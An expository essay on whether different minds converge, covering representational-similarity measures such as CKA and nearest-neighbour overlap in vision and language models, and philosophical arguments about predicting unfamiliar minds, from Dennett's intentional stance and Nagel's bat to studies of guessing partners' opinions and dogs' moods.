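A network encodes each input as a list of numbers, often thousands long. Researchers can't match these lists number by number across two networks, so they compare which inputs each network encodes alike. The degree to which two systems agree on this is called their *representational similarity*. It matters for reasoning because a network usually extends what it learns about one thing to others that it encodes similarly. If it encodes whales much like fish, it is more likely to predict that whales have gills. Representational similarity therefore roughly indicates whether two learners share an inductive bias.

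To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that two networks encode each animal as a single number.

| | Dog | Cat | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Second network | −4 | 1 | 3 |

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of animals. For each network, we multiply the numbers for each pair, including each animal with itself, to get a table of similarities. (The numbers must average zero, as these do.) If K is the first network's table and L is the second's,

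CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Here it is 256/364, or 0.70.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* uses only the closest items. For each animal, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network and take the share that appear on both lists. With k = 1, the cat is the nearest neighbour of both the dog and the jellyfish in both networks. The cat's own nearest neighbour is the dog in the first network and the jellyfish in the second. The overlap is therefore 1 for the dog, 1 for the jellyfish and 0 for the cat, which gives an average of 2/3. Two networks can score highly on this measure even if the distances between neighbours differ.

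### What chance can produce

Even unrelated networks share some neighbours. Among n items, each neighbour on the first network's list has a chance of k/(n − 1) of also being on the second's, so the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1)

Chance would give a score of 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,001. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures, and their highest score between language and vision was 0.16. That is about sixteen times chance, but it means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

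Chance has a larger effect on CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated networks get higher scores the more numbers they use to encode each item. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected score when somebody pairs the items at random:

expected CKA = √(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

Here d₁ and d₂ are roughly the numbers of independent directions in which the two networks' encodings vary. With 1,001 items, the expected score is 0.1 if both are 100 and 0.4 if both are 400. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. Larger networks could therefore seem to converge even if they have no more in common than smaller ones.

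Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and then calculate

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with zero as the minimum. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that global convergence largely disappears, while networks still increasingly agree about which items are neighbours.

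In October 2026 Shi and colleagues replied that the correction can remove a real trend. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the correction turns a rise into a fall. Shi and colleagues measured trends in families of language models on a scale from 1, where similarity rises with every increase in size, to −1, where it always falls. Correction changed the trend in the LLaMA-1 family from 0.68 to −0.85, though they had only three sizes to compare. In another family, Pythia, the trend barely changed. When they chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, correction did not change the trend's sign in any of the four families they tested.

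So Gröger and colleagues are right that rising CKA scores were poor evidence for global convergence, and Shi and colleagues are right that the missing trend is poor evidence against it. The neighbour result isn't entirely secure either. When Shi and colleagues scaled the activations (the numbers that the units produce) in a different but ordinary way for one family, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. A trend that this choice can reverse is a weak basis for a prediction about all intelligent beings.

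You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, looked for global agreement that doesn't depend on exact distances. They linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible tree, and found that more capable networks shared more links, even after correction. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one.

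Comparisons with human brains have a similar problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies, most of which try to predict a person's brain activity from a language model's activations. Several found that larger models give better predictions, and the review concludes that the evidence as a whole supports convergence. But when one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This suggests that at least some of the advantage came from larger models having more activations to predict with.

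### Broad categories and fine detail

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision model and a language model agree much less about which items are similar when they have more items to choose from. The overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 in one of 15 million. A collection of a thousand pictures may include only a few vehicles, so any two reasonably good networks will pick the others as a car's neighbours. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

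Shi and colleagues attribute this fall at least partly to the stricter test, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. But two vision models, or two language models, kept much of their agreement in the larger collections even under the stricter test. So networks share fine detail mostly with other networks that take the same kind of input.

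Captions leave a lot out, which might explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues tried longer captions, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that mostly reflects broad groupings, but only 51 to 58 per cent on one that compares the order of all the distances. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge also aren't becoming more like vision models as fast as Huh and colleagues' results would have predicted.

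Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer another explanation of why systems agree. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. In their view, two systems develop similar representations to the extent that their senses, goals, surroundings and resources overlap, and there need not be a single best picture of reality for them to approach. Bats use echoes, rats use whiskers and we use our eyes, but all of us need to know where obstacles are. They argue that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't develop human representations, because it would still have a bee's body and needs.

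This fits the difference between broad and fine agreement better than a single destination does. It is also harder to refute, because almost any amount of similarity could be explained by some amount of overlap. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the overlap first and then predict the similarity. If it is right, we could expect an alien that moves among solid obstacles to share our category for them, but we would have less reason to expect it to classify animals or illnesses as we do.

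### From question to answer

Two minds could encode a question in the same way and then work on it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for this in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used 800 problems, 200 each on arithmetic, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each model, they found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers before it pre-decision and the rest post-decision.

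The average CKA between the 14 smaller models was 0.875 before the decision stage and 0.274 after it. The score fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that language models take in a problem in a similar way but do not share a way of reasoning about it.

Their own control weakens the first half of that conclusion. Untrained networks, whose parameters were still random, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained networks. A network that has learned nothing can still turn similar inputs into similar numbers, so a score of 0.875 is weak evidence that the models have learned to understand problems in the same way.

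Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger difference in CKA for one pair of models, which scored about 0.81 untrained and 0.01 trained. He attributes this to a few very large activations that distort the measure. On nearest-neighbour overlap, his trained networks scored 0.18 or more and his untrained ones about 0.05. Usama and Chang found trained networks less alike than untrained ones on this measure as well as on CKA, with overlaps of 0.435 and 0.592, so it isn't clear whether training makes networks more or less alike.

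The second half of Usama and Chang's conclusion, about reasoning, is also less certain than it looks. They recorded activations only at the last token (a word or part of one) of the question, when a model that solves an arithmetic problem by writing out its working hasn't yet written any of it. The models also have different vocabularies, which Usama and Chang use to explain why the very first layers have almost nothing in common. This difference could also lower the score in the last layers, where each model is about to choose its own next token. The paper elsewhere gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for everything after the decision.

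Usama and Chang cite a proof by Lukas Braun and colleagues that, in a simple type of network, similarity of internal states can be completely unrelated to similarity of behaviour. They use it to warn against inferring shared reasoning from a high similarity score, but it is equally a reason not to infer different reasoning from a low one. If one clerk adds up a bill on paper and another uses an abacus, their intermediate states look nothing alike, even if both add the units first and carry the tens.

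Their results on difficulty are more informative. The models were more alike on problems that few of them could solve (0.897) than on problems that most could (0.830). Pairs of models were also more alike when both got a problem wrong than when both got it right. This finding fits a philosophical objection that Landau and Keren (2026) make in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that even if two networks have the same internal pattern, that doesn't settle what the pattern represents. A state that usually occurs in response to dogs, and sometimes to horses in bad light, might stand for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog. Two networks could share that state and both mistake the same horse for a dog.

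Arithmetic was the exception, with the models more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to resemble one another, while a science question allows several good ways to reach the answer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say that it needs a separate test. If it is right, mathematics may limit the procedures a successful reasoner can use as well as the answers it can reach. But the exception concerns only difficulty, and doesn't show that similarity falls any less after the decision stage for arithmetic.

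A more direct way to test whether two networks work alike is to put the activations of one into the other. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small translator between pairs of models. Given one model's encoding of a question, the translator picked out the other model's encoding of the same question from 20 candidates 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. He then inserted the translated activations into the second model as it wrote. In one of three pairs, the output resembled the right question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when he inserted activations from the wrong question. In the other two pairs, the output never resembled the right question. The experiment is small, but it suggests that an outsider might be able to translate a mind's encodings without being able to make another mind use them.

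### Proofs by machines

In 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, certified the proof, and human experts came to understand it.

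The certificate shows that the finished proof meets our standards of deduction. Lean would check an alien's proof the same way, if we could translate it, however the alien had found it. The certificate therefore doesn't show how the machine found its proof. It also can't show that a different kind of mind would adopt our standards on its own, because people chose the conjecture and the rules, and Lean rejects anything that breaks those rules.

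The experts' part matters more for the question of aliens, because a proof can be valid even if we can't understand it. A computer can certify a proof that is far too long for anybody to read. Rescher thought that alien science might be beyond our reach, but this case is some evidence that we can learn mathematics that a very different architecture discovered. One proof can't show how often we would succeed.

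### Learning from people

All of these systems learned from us, which limits what they can show about aliens. A language model's training text contains textbooks, proofs, arguments and corrections of bad arguments. When the model flags a contradiction as an error, the simplest explanation is that it learned to do so from people. For the same reason, a language model's success at predicting people is not a good guide to how well an alien would predict them.

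Vision models have had less contact with language, but they learned from photographs that people took of things that interested them. The tests also pair pictures with captions that people wrote for them. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and text in the Wikipedia collection contain very similar information by design. He said most of what we encounter in the world is harder to translate, and pointed out that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

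The networks also have similar designs. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017, and many learned from much the same web pages. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They add that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Usama and Chang's 16 models are therefore closer to one independent case than to 16, like species that inherited an ability from a shared ancestor.

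This makes disagreement between networks more informative than agreement. Networks with similar designs and overlapping data would probably agree about many things even if there were no universal way to represent the world. Where even these networks differ, an alien with neither our data nor our designs could easily differ more. Some of the differences may be mistakes that better networks will stop making, and the models in Usama and Chang's study were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But other differences look like workable alternatives. Bosch and colleagues note that most conventionally trained vision networks, although they learned from our own photographs, recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape.

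## Arguments about whether one mind can model another built differently

When a picture combines the outline of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant, people nearly always see a cat. A conventional vision network relies mainly on texture, so it tends to label the picture an elephant. A researcher who predicts the network's answer by asking herself what she would say will get it wrong. If she knows that the network relies on texture, she will probably get it right, even though the picture still looks like a cat to her.

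We can sometimes predict a mind that works quite differently from ours, though not always by the method most natural to us.

### Three ways to predict a chess player

The natural method is mental simulation, which means working out what we would think in the other's place. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal argued in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon afterwards, that people mostly understand one another this way. Other philosophers think people rely on a *theory*, a large stock of rules about minds that they mostly apply without noticing. One rule might be that anyone who wants something, and believes an action will get it, will normally take that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how it will fly by calculating from aerodynamics or by building a model and testing it. In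 mental simulation, people use their own minds as the model.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much physics he knows. He thought that pretending to have another person's beliefs was no different. Heal and Goldman replied that he was right about the bridge, because a bridge is nothing like him, but that when two systems work alike, one can run the same process as the other without knowing how it works. An alien would presumably resemble us less than another person does and more than a bridge does, but we don't know how closely.

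Heal also argues that simulation has limits even between people. If we know a friend wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it, we can work out that he will call the restaurant. But if he has taken a strange drug, we can't work out what happens next by imagining his situation, because the drug doesn't act on him by giving him reasons, so we need to know what it does. By this standard, we have the best chance of simulating an alien when it reasons from premises we can state, and very little chance when its chemistry affects its mood.

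Dennett's own method does not require knowing how the target works. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three "stances" we can take towards an object. We could predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts, or assume that it works as its makers intended and expect it to ring at the time it was set for. With people, animals and chess computers we usually take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the target as a rational agent. We credit it with the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to observe, and the desires it ought to have, given its nature. Then we predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate when the target acts less rationally than we predicted.

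| Method | How to predict a chess opponent | What must be true of her |
|---|---|---|
| Mental simulation | Imagine being in her position and see which move appeals | Her mind turns the same situation into the same decision as ours |
| Theory | Apply what we know about her, such as that she overlooks long diagonal moves when short of time | She behaves regularly, and we have had a chance to learn how |
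| Intentional stance | Find the best moves for someone who wants to win | She is fairly rational, and we are right about what she wants |

In chess, the intentional stance rarely predicts a single move, but it rules out most of the legal ones. Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have any merit. The method also works whatever the target's architecture, which is why Deep Blue's programmers could expect the machine to win without knowing its moves.

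Dennett's intentional stance is weakest with aliens when it has to assign them desires. His list of basic human desires is survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The list is a good guide to other mammals, but a creature that reproduces once and then dies might care about very different things. Cocconi and Morrison took something like this stance towards the aliens they thought might be sending signals, and the assumption they could least support was that those aliens wanted to talk to us.

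Dennett thinks that aliens would also have to use the intentional stance. He imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the path of every particle. A woman on the telephone asks her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every braking and near miss on the way, so the listener's success looks like magic to him. Dennett argues that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, since the listener's prediction would still have held if the husband had taken another road or bought the wine elsewhere. He adds that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must at least see *themselves* as having beliefs and aims. If so, they have the concepts needed to predict us from our beliefs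 and aims, though they might know no more about what we want than we know about what they want.

### Running another mind on a human brain

Yudkowsky explains in *Humans in Funny Suits* why we find it easy to simulate other people and why simulation should fail with aliens. A human brain is too complicated to predict cell by cell, and nobody can write a program that predicts people as well as their friends do. We can predict other people because our own brains work the same way. To predict what an angry man will do, we take on a faint version of his anger and his beliefs, and notice what we then want to do. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference". Our ancestors did not need a more general method, because they only had to model human minds in detail.

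The method fails when the other mind has a part that ours lacks. Yudkowsky's example is an alien with no sense of humour that watches a Marx Brothers film and can't imagine why anyone would want to. He tells the reader not to pity it, since "you've never antled". The word is deliberately meaningless to us, because we lack the mental machinery to simulate antling, whatever it is. A reader of the essay observed that people find it easier to imagine a human with something missing than one with something added. That may be why science fiction has many aliens without emotions and few with new ones.

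Natural selection is a more extreme case, because it produces complicated designs without having a mind. In the 1960s some biologists expected animals to hold back from breeding when food was short, for the good of the species, as a sensible planner would arrange. But selection generally favours the animals that leave the most descendants, even when this is bad for the species. Biologists had to learn not to ask what they would do in selection's place, and they now predict its results with mathematics.

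Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about emotions and senses, but much less so about inference. He mentions an alien from a universe with four dimensions of space, and rightly says that we can't make our brains see as it would. But we can still calculate that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, and prove that the alien could untangle any knot in a closed loop of string without cutting it, which is impossible in three dimensions. The alien might see both facts at a glance, as Aquinas's angels would, but it would agree with us about them.

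### Knowing what a bat will do

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the best-known argument that some minds are closed to us. Nagel says that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like, for the animal, to be that animal. He assumes that bats are conscious, since they are mammals. But most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, listening for the echoes of their own shrieks, and he argues that this is unlike any sense of ours. We build everything we imagine out of our own experience. If we imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down in an attic, we learn at most what it would be like for *us* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat, which is what Nagel wanted to know.

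Nagel allowed that we might partly imagine a bat's experience, and mentioned blind people who detect objects by clicking or tapping a cane. Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon, in *Human Echolocation*, suggest that most of us have a little of this ability. Anyone can test this by reading aloud with a book close to their face, then taking the book away and listening for the difference. Bat sonar may therefore be less foreign than Nagel supposed. His argument doesn't depend on bats, though, and it would apply more strongly to an alien whose senses had no human counterpart.

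Readers have often taken Nagel to be more pessimistic than he is. In the preface to a new edition, Nagel (2024) writes that he meant to show that science must expand to deal with subjective experience, not that experience is beyond it. He has also rejected the claim that, on his view, we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel's argument is about what an experience is like, which is a separate matter from what a creature will conclude. A biologist who knows that an echo returning from a moth after six milliseconds means the moth is about a metre away can predict that a hungry bat will treat it as being at that distance, without knowing how the echo sounds to the bat. Nagel makes a similar point when he says that a Martian who couldn't see could still understand lightning as a physical phenomenon. The Martian might agree with our physicists about why lightning tends to strike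 tall trees without knowing what a flash looks like.

Conclusions that depend on an experience are harder to predict for a mind that has never had it. The philosopher Colin McGinn reverses Nagel's example and imagines an intelligent bat that hears only one pitch and wonders what human hearing is like. Such a bat could measure the frequencies in a symphony and say which notes were higher. But it would struggle to predict which of two new tunes people would find sad, unless it had studied their reactions to many others. If aliens drew some of their conclusions from feelings we lack, we would likewise have to study their reactions to predict those conclusions.

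Dennett thinks we can learn everything important about the bat. He suggests a game in which one person describes what a bat is experiencing and another looks for evidence against the description. If someone says that a bat hears an eagle from far away, a biologist can reply that its sonar only works over a few metres. Someone who says that bats must find their own shrieks deafening is also wrong, because a muscle shuts down the bat's hearing in time with each shriek. Dennett would provisionally accept any description that survived all such objections, because he thinks we treat descriptions of each other's experiences the same way. Nagel could fairly reply that the surviving description would still be in human terms, but the game would teach us a great deal about what bats can detect, remember and confuse, which is most of what we would need to predict them.

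The philosopher Kathleen Akins questioned whether the bat has a point of view at all. She compared the part of its brain that processes echoes to a control panel, with dials for a target's distance, direction and suitability as food. Simple rules could connect the dials to the wings, such as "turn sharply upwards when something large looms ahead". The bat might then hunt well without any overall picture of a world of trees and moths, and in that case there may be nothing it is like to be a bat.

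Sean Allen-Hermanson replies in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* that bats are more flexible than this. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the chase as though it remembered what it was chasing, whereas a creature following a fixed script would go back to the start of its hunting routine. Akins also considered only sonar, but bats can see. In one experiment, partly deafened bats in dim light avoided strings two millimetres thick by sight. Allen-Hermanson concludes that bats are almost certainly conscious, which goes further than the evidence, since a robot could also keep track of moths. His argument about behaviour is stronger than Akins's. A bat that worked like her panel of dials would react differently to a dodging moth than a bat with a memory would, so biologists could find out which description is right without settling what the chase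 is like for the bat.

### Whether any mind can understand any other

Computer science seems to offer more hope that one mind can model another built differently. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can emulate any other computer. If an alien's mind works like a program, which some philosophers doubt, a person with enough time and paper could carry out each of its steps by hand.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further, claiming that humans can explain anything that anyone can explain. He calls people "universal explainers" and holds that there is only one kind. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have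 for centuries. He thinks believing in a limit that no amount of speed or memory could remove is little better than believing in the supernatural.

Speed and memory can still be serious obstacles. Suppose an alien mind takes 10^15 simple steps a second. A person doing one step a second by hand would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thought. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would run the same mind a thousand times faster than the alien does, so Deutsch is right about this alien. But if the mind took 10^30 steps a second, the computer would need about 32,000 years for each second of thought.

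*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues against Deutsch that all universal computers have the same reach in theory but differ in what they can do in practice, because every real machine has limited speed and memory.

A mind can carry out a program without understanding it. A comment on Deutsch's argument in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a child in kindergarten could learn the few basic operations from which all computation is built and then, in principle, perform any computation with no idea what it was for. This example seriously weakens the step from universal computers to universal explainers. It is less of a problem for predicting aliens, since a child who somehow ran an alien's program to the end could read out the alien's conclusion.

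We would also have to obtain the program, and behaviour alone may not reveal it. A simple creature might look at ten yes-or-no facts about its surroundings and either approach or retreat. If we had watched it in all but 20 of the 1,024 possible combinations of facts, just over a million rules would still fit what we had seen, because the creature could do either in each remaining case. We would choose the simplest rule, and for a creature like this we might well be right. But if a mind responded to a thousand facts, we could never watch it in more than a tiny fraction of the cases.

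McGinn is better known for an idea that opposes Deutsch's. In 1989 he proposed that a mind is *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. A rat is closed to things that a monkey understands, and a monkey to things that we understand, so he saw no reason to think that humans can understand everything. He suspected that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. Nagel also thought there might be facts that humans could never understand because of how our minds are structured.

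Deutsch would say that people, unlike monkeys, have crossed a threshold beyond which no idea is closed to them. That may be true, but the fact that brains are universal computers doesn't establish it. A cheap microchip with enough memory attached is universal too, and it can't explain anything. McGinn's positive evidence is also thin, because our failure to explain consciousness so far may mean only that the problem is hard. We have come to understand some ideas that no human thought of first, such as the machine's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Even if some alien ideas are closed to us, we could still learn to predict an alien that used them, as a dog predicts from the sound of keys that its owner is going out.

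### The chess player who loses

The intentional stance requires us to know what the target wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't work this out by choosing the simplest explanation of the target's behavior when we don't know how rational the target is.

They describe an agent with three parts. The *reward* R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The *planner* p turns a reward into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill and all its biases. The *policy* π is the behaviour that results, meaning what the agent does in every situation:

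p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose a chess player called Nora has three moves to choose from in a game that can't end in a draw. Her score for each move is the chance that she gets the result she wants minus the chance that she gets the opposite.

| Move | Nora's chance of winning | Score if she wants to win | Score if she wants to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
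| Protect her queen | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Exchange queens | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Leave her queen to be captured | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Nora leaves her queen to be captured in a chess game, and she loses. We would predict exactly that move if she wanted to win but played so badly that she chose the worst move for winning, and also if she wanted to lose and played well enough to choose the best move for losing.

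If she always played like this, watching more games wouldn't help. She might groan when her opponent takes the queen, but a groan is only more behaviour, and Nora could be someone who groans when she is pleased. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same trick works for every agent. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

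If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Even a world champion might want to lose and be so hopeless at losing that she wins every time.

By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of complexity, simplicity gives no dependable reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its opposite, though most people would reject the opposite as needlessly complicated. The measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and reversing two signs takes very little code. Either explanation could turn out slightly shorter, depending on the programming language.

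Some empty explanations are probably simpler than either. Nora may want nothing and just make the moves she makes, or she may want to make exactly those moves and succeed every time. A realistic account of a person has to include her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for something if they have just been thinking about a large number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account contains information that isn't in the behaviour itself, so a preference for short descriptions would count against it. They support this claim with examples and call it a conjecture.

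In the proof, the observer already knows what Nora would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to predict. We would never know that much about an alien. We would have seen a few of its actions and would want to know its goals so that we could predict the rest. Suppose an alien probe circles the Earth for a year and leaves without landing. We might expect a better probe next time if its makers wanted it to land, but one that stays further away if they wanted it to keep its distance.

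People usually agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about goals and rationality that we didn't get from observing behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. One example is Dennett's rule that we should credit a target with the desires it ought to have. Davidson's principle of charity is a similar assumption about beliefs. These assumptions vary somewhat even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

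Dennett accepts that two quite different interpretations could fit a person equally well, but he thinks this hardly matters in practice because people are so complex that a rival interpretation would be very hard to find. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal fits people of any complexity, so complexity can't protect us from choosing the wrong interpretation. We avoid that mistake because we are interpreting members of our own species, and our assumptions about them are mostly right. With an alien, we would be using the same assumptions without knowing whether they were true of it. We could do better if we could examine the alien's brain or its machines, which a radio signal wouldn't let us do. For example, if we saw that a player compared dozens of positions before each move, we would know it was doing more than repeating a list.

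### Whether clever aliens are conscious

Nagel assumed that bats are conscious because they are mammals, a reason that doesn't extend to aliens. Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, offer a reason to think aliens are conscious that doesn't depend on kinship. Since Copernicus, astronomers have done well by assuming that our position in the universe is nothing special. If many species elsewhere behaved in ways as sophisticated as ours, but we were conscious and they were not, we would be inexplicably lucky. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume that such aliens are conscious unless we have a particular reason to doubt it. They make an exception for things designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, including many robots, because the design explains why they show those signs.

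If they are right, the alien is conscious, but we would know no more than before about what its experience is like or what it would conclude. Consciousness alone doesn't determine a mind's conclusions, since people are all conscious and still disagree about many things.

One objection is that consciousness may depend on what a brain is made of. Ned Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have each argued that something about living brains like ours might be essential to it. An alien made of different materials could then behave just as cleverly and feel nothing. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, answer with a second argument from luck:

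- The universe contains at least a thousand species that behave in sophisticated ways. (If it has about a trillion galaxies, that is one species for every billion galaxies.)
- These species are made of substantially different materials.
- It would be too great a coincidence if only those made like us were conscious, so some of the others are conscious as well.

Pober and Schwitzgebel add that their critics have mostly considered what *humanlike* consciousness requires, while an alien's experience might be very different from ours.

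The appeal to luck is reasonable if the second premise is true, but a critic could reject that premise by arguing that evolution may be able to produce sophisticated behaviour only with something very like nerve cells. Most clever species would then have such cells, so we wouldn't be unusually lucky to be conscious, even if consciousness required them. Pober and Schwitzgebel defend the premise by considering which chemistries could support life. The animals we know can't settle the matter, because bees, octopuses, bats and people all inherited their nerve cells from a common ancestor.

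## Tests of predicting and deciphering unfamiliar minds

Mental simulation is most likely to work between two people, who have the same kind of brain and can say afterwards whether a prediction was right. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports that when 336 volunteers were given descriptions of some tests of predicting another person's mind, about two thirds thought participants would do better if they imagined themselves in the other person's position.

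### Guessing what a partner thinks

In 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues asked some participants to imagine being the person they were judging and gave a control group no such advice. The first 15 experiments mostly used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion on a face, telling real smiles from fake ones, or catching lies. In the later experiments, people predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers, friends and spouses. Overall, imagining the other person's perspective made people less accurate by 0.23 of a standard deviation. This effect was small and appeared in some experiments but not others, so the safest conclusion is that the advice doesn't help.

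The last experiment added a group who could ask their partners. It used 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
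| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about 2.9 right. After ten years together, the people who imagined their partner's day got about one more right than that, but believed they had got more than 13 right. Even those who had asked about everything missed more than half, because their partners had answered in words that they still had to convert into numbers.

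The people who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had used statements with uncorrelated answers, so knowing one answer didn't help predict another. People's opinions are often correlated, and we have some idea which ones are, but we would have no such idea about an alien's opinions.

These experiments tested a piece of advice, not quite simulation itself. Eyal and colleagues point out that the control groups were also trying to predict someone, and many of them may have imagined the other person's situation without being told to. The advice did make people less self-centred in one puzzle, where a girl puts her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it to a red one while the girl is out. Participants who imagined being the girl were less likely to expect her to look in the red container. But people can set aside their own view and still not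 know the other person's. In an older study that Eyal and colleagues cite, married couples would have predicted each other better by assuming they agreed about everything. That works because married people tend to have similar views, and we can't assume an alien's views are similar to ours.

### Reading a dog

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University filmed one dog in situations likely to please or upset him, such as getting praise or meeting a cat. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* reports that they then showed the videos to 400 students. The students could tell the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones when they could see the whole scene. When the researchers blacked out everything except the dog, the students' average ratings for the two kinds of situation did not differ.

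In a second experiment, 513 people watched videos that combined the dog's reaction to one thing with footage of another. In one video he seemed to be looking at a toy but had been reacting to a vacuum cleaner. People rated him happy if the situation was pleasant and sad if it wasn't, more or less regardless of what he did. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that most of them believed they were judging by his behaviour, and that in the first experiment people with more experience of dogs were less likely to recognise his negative states.

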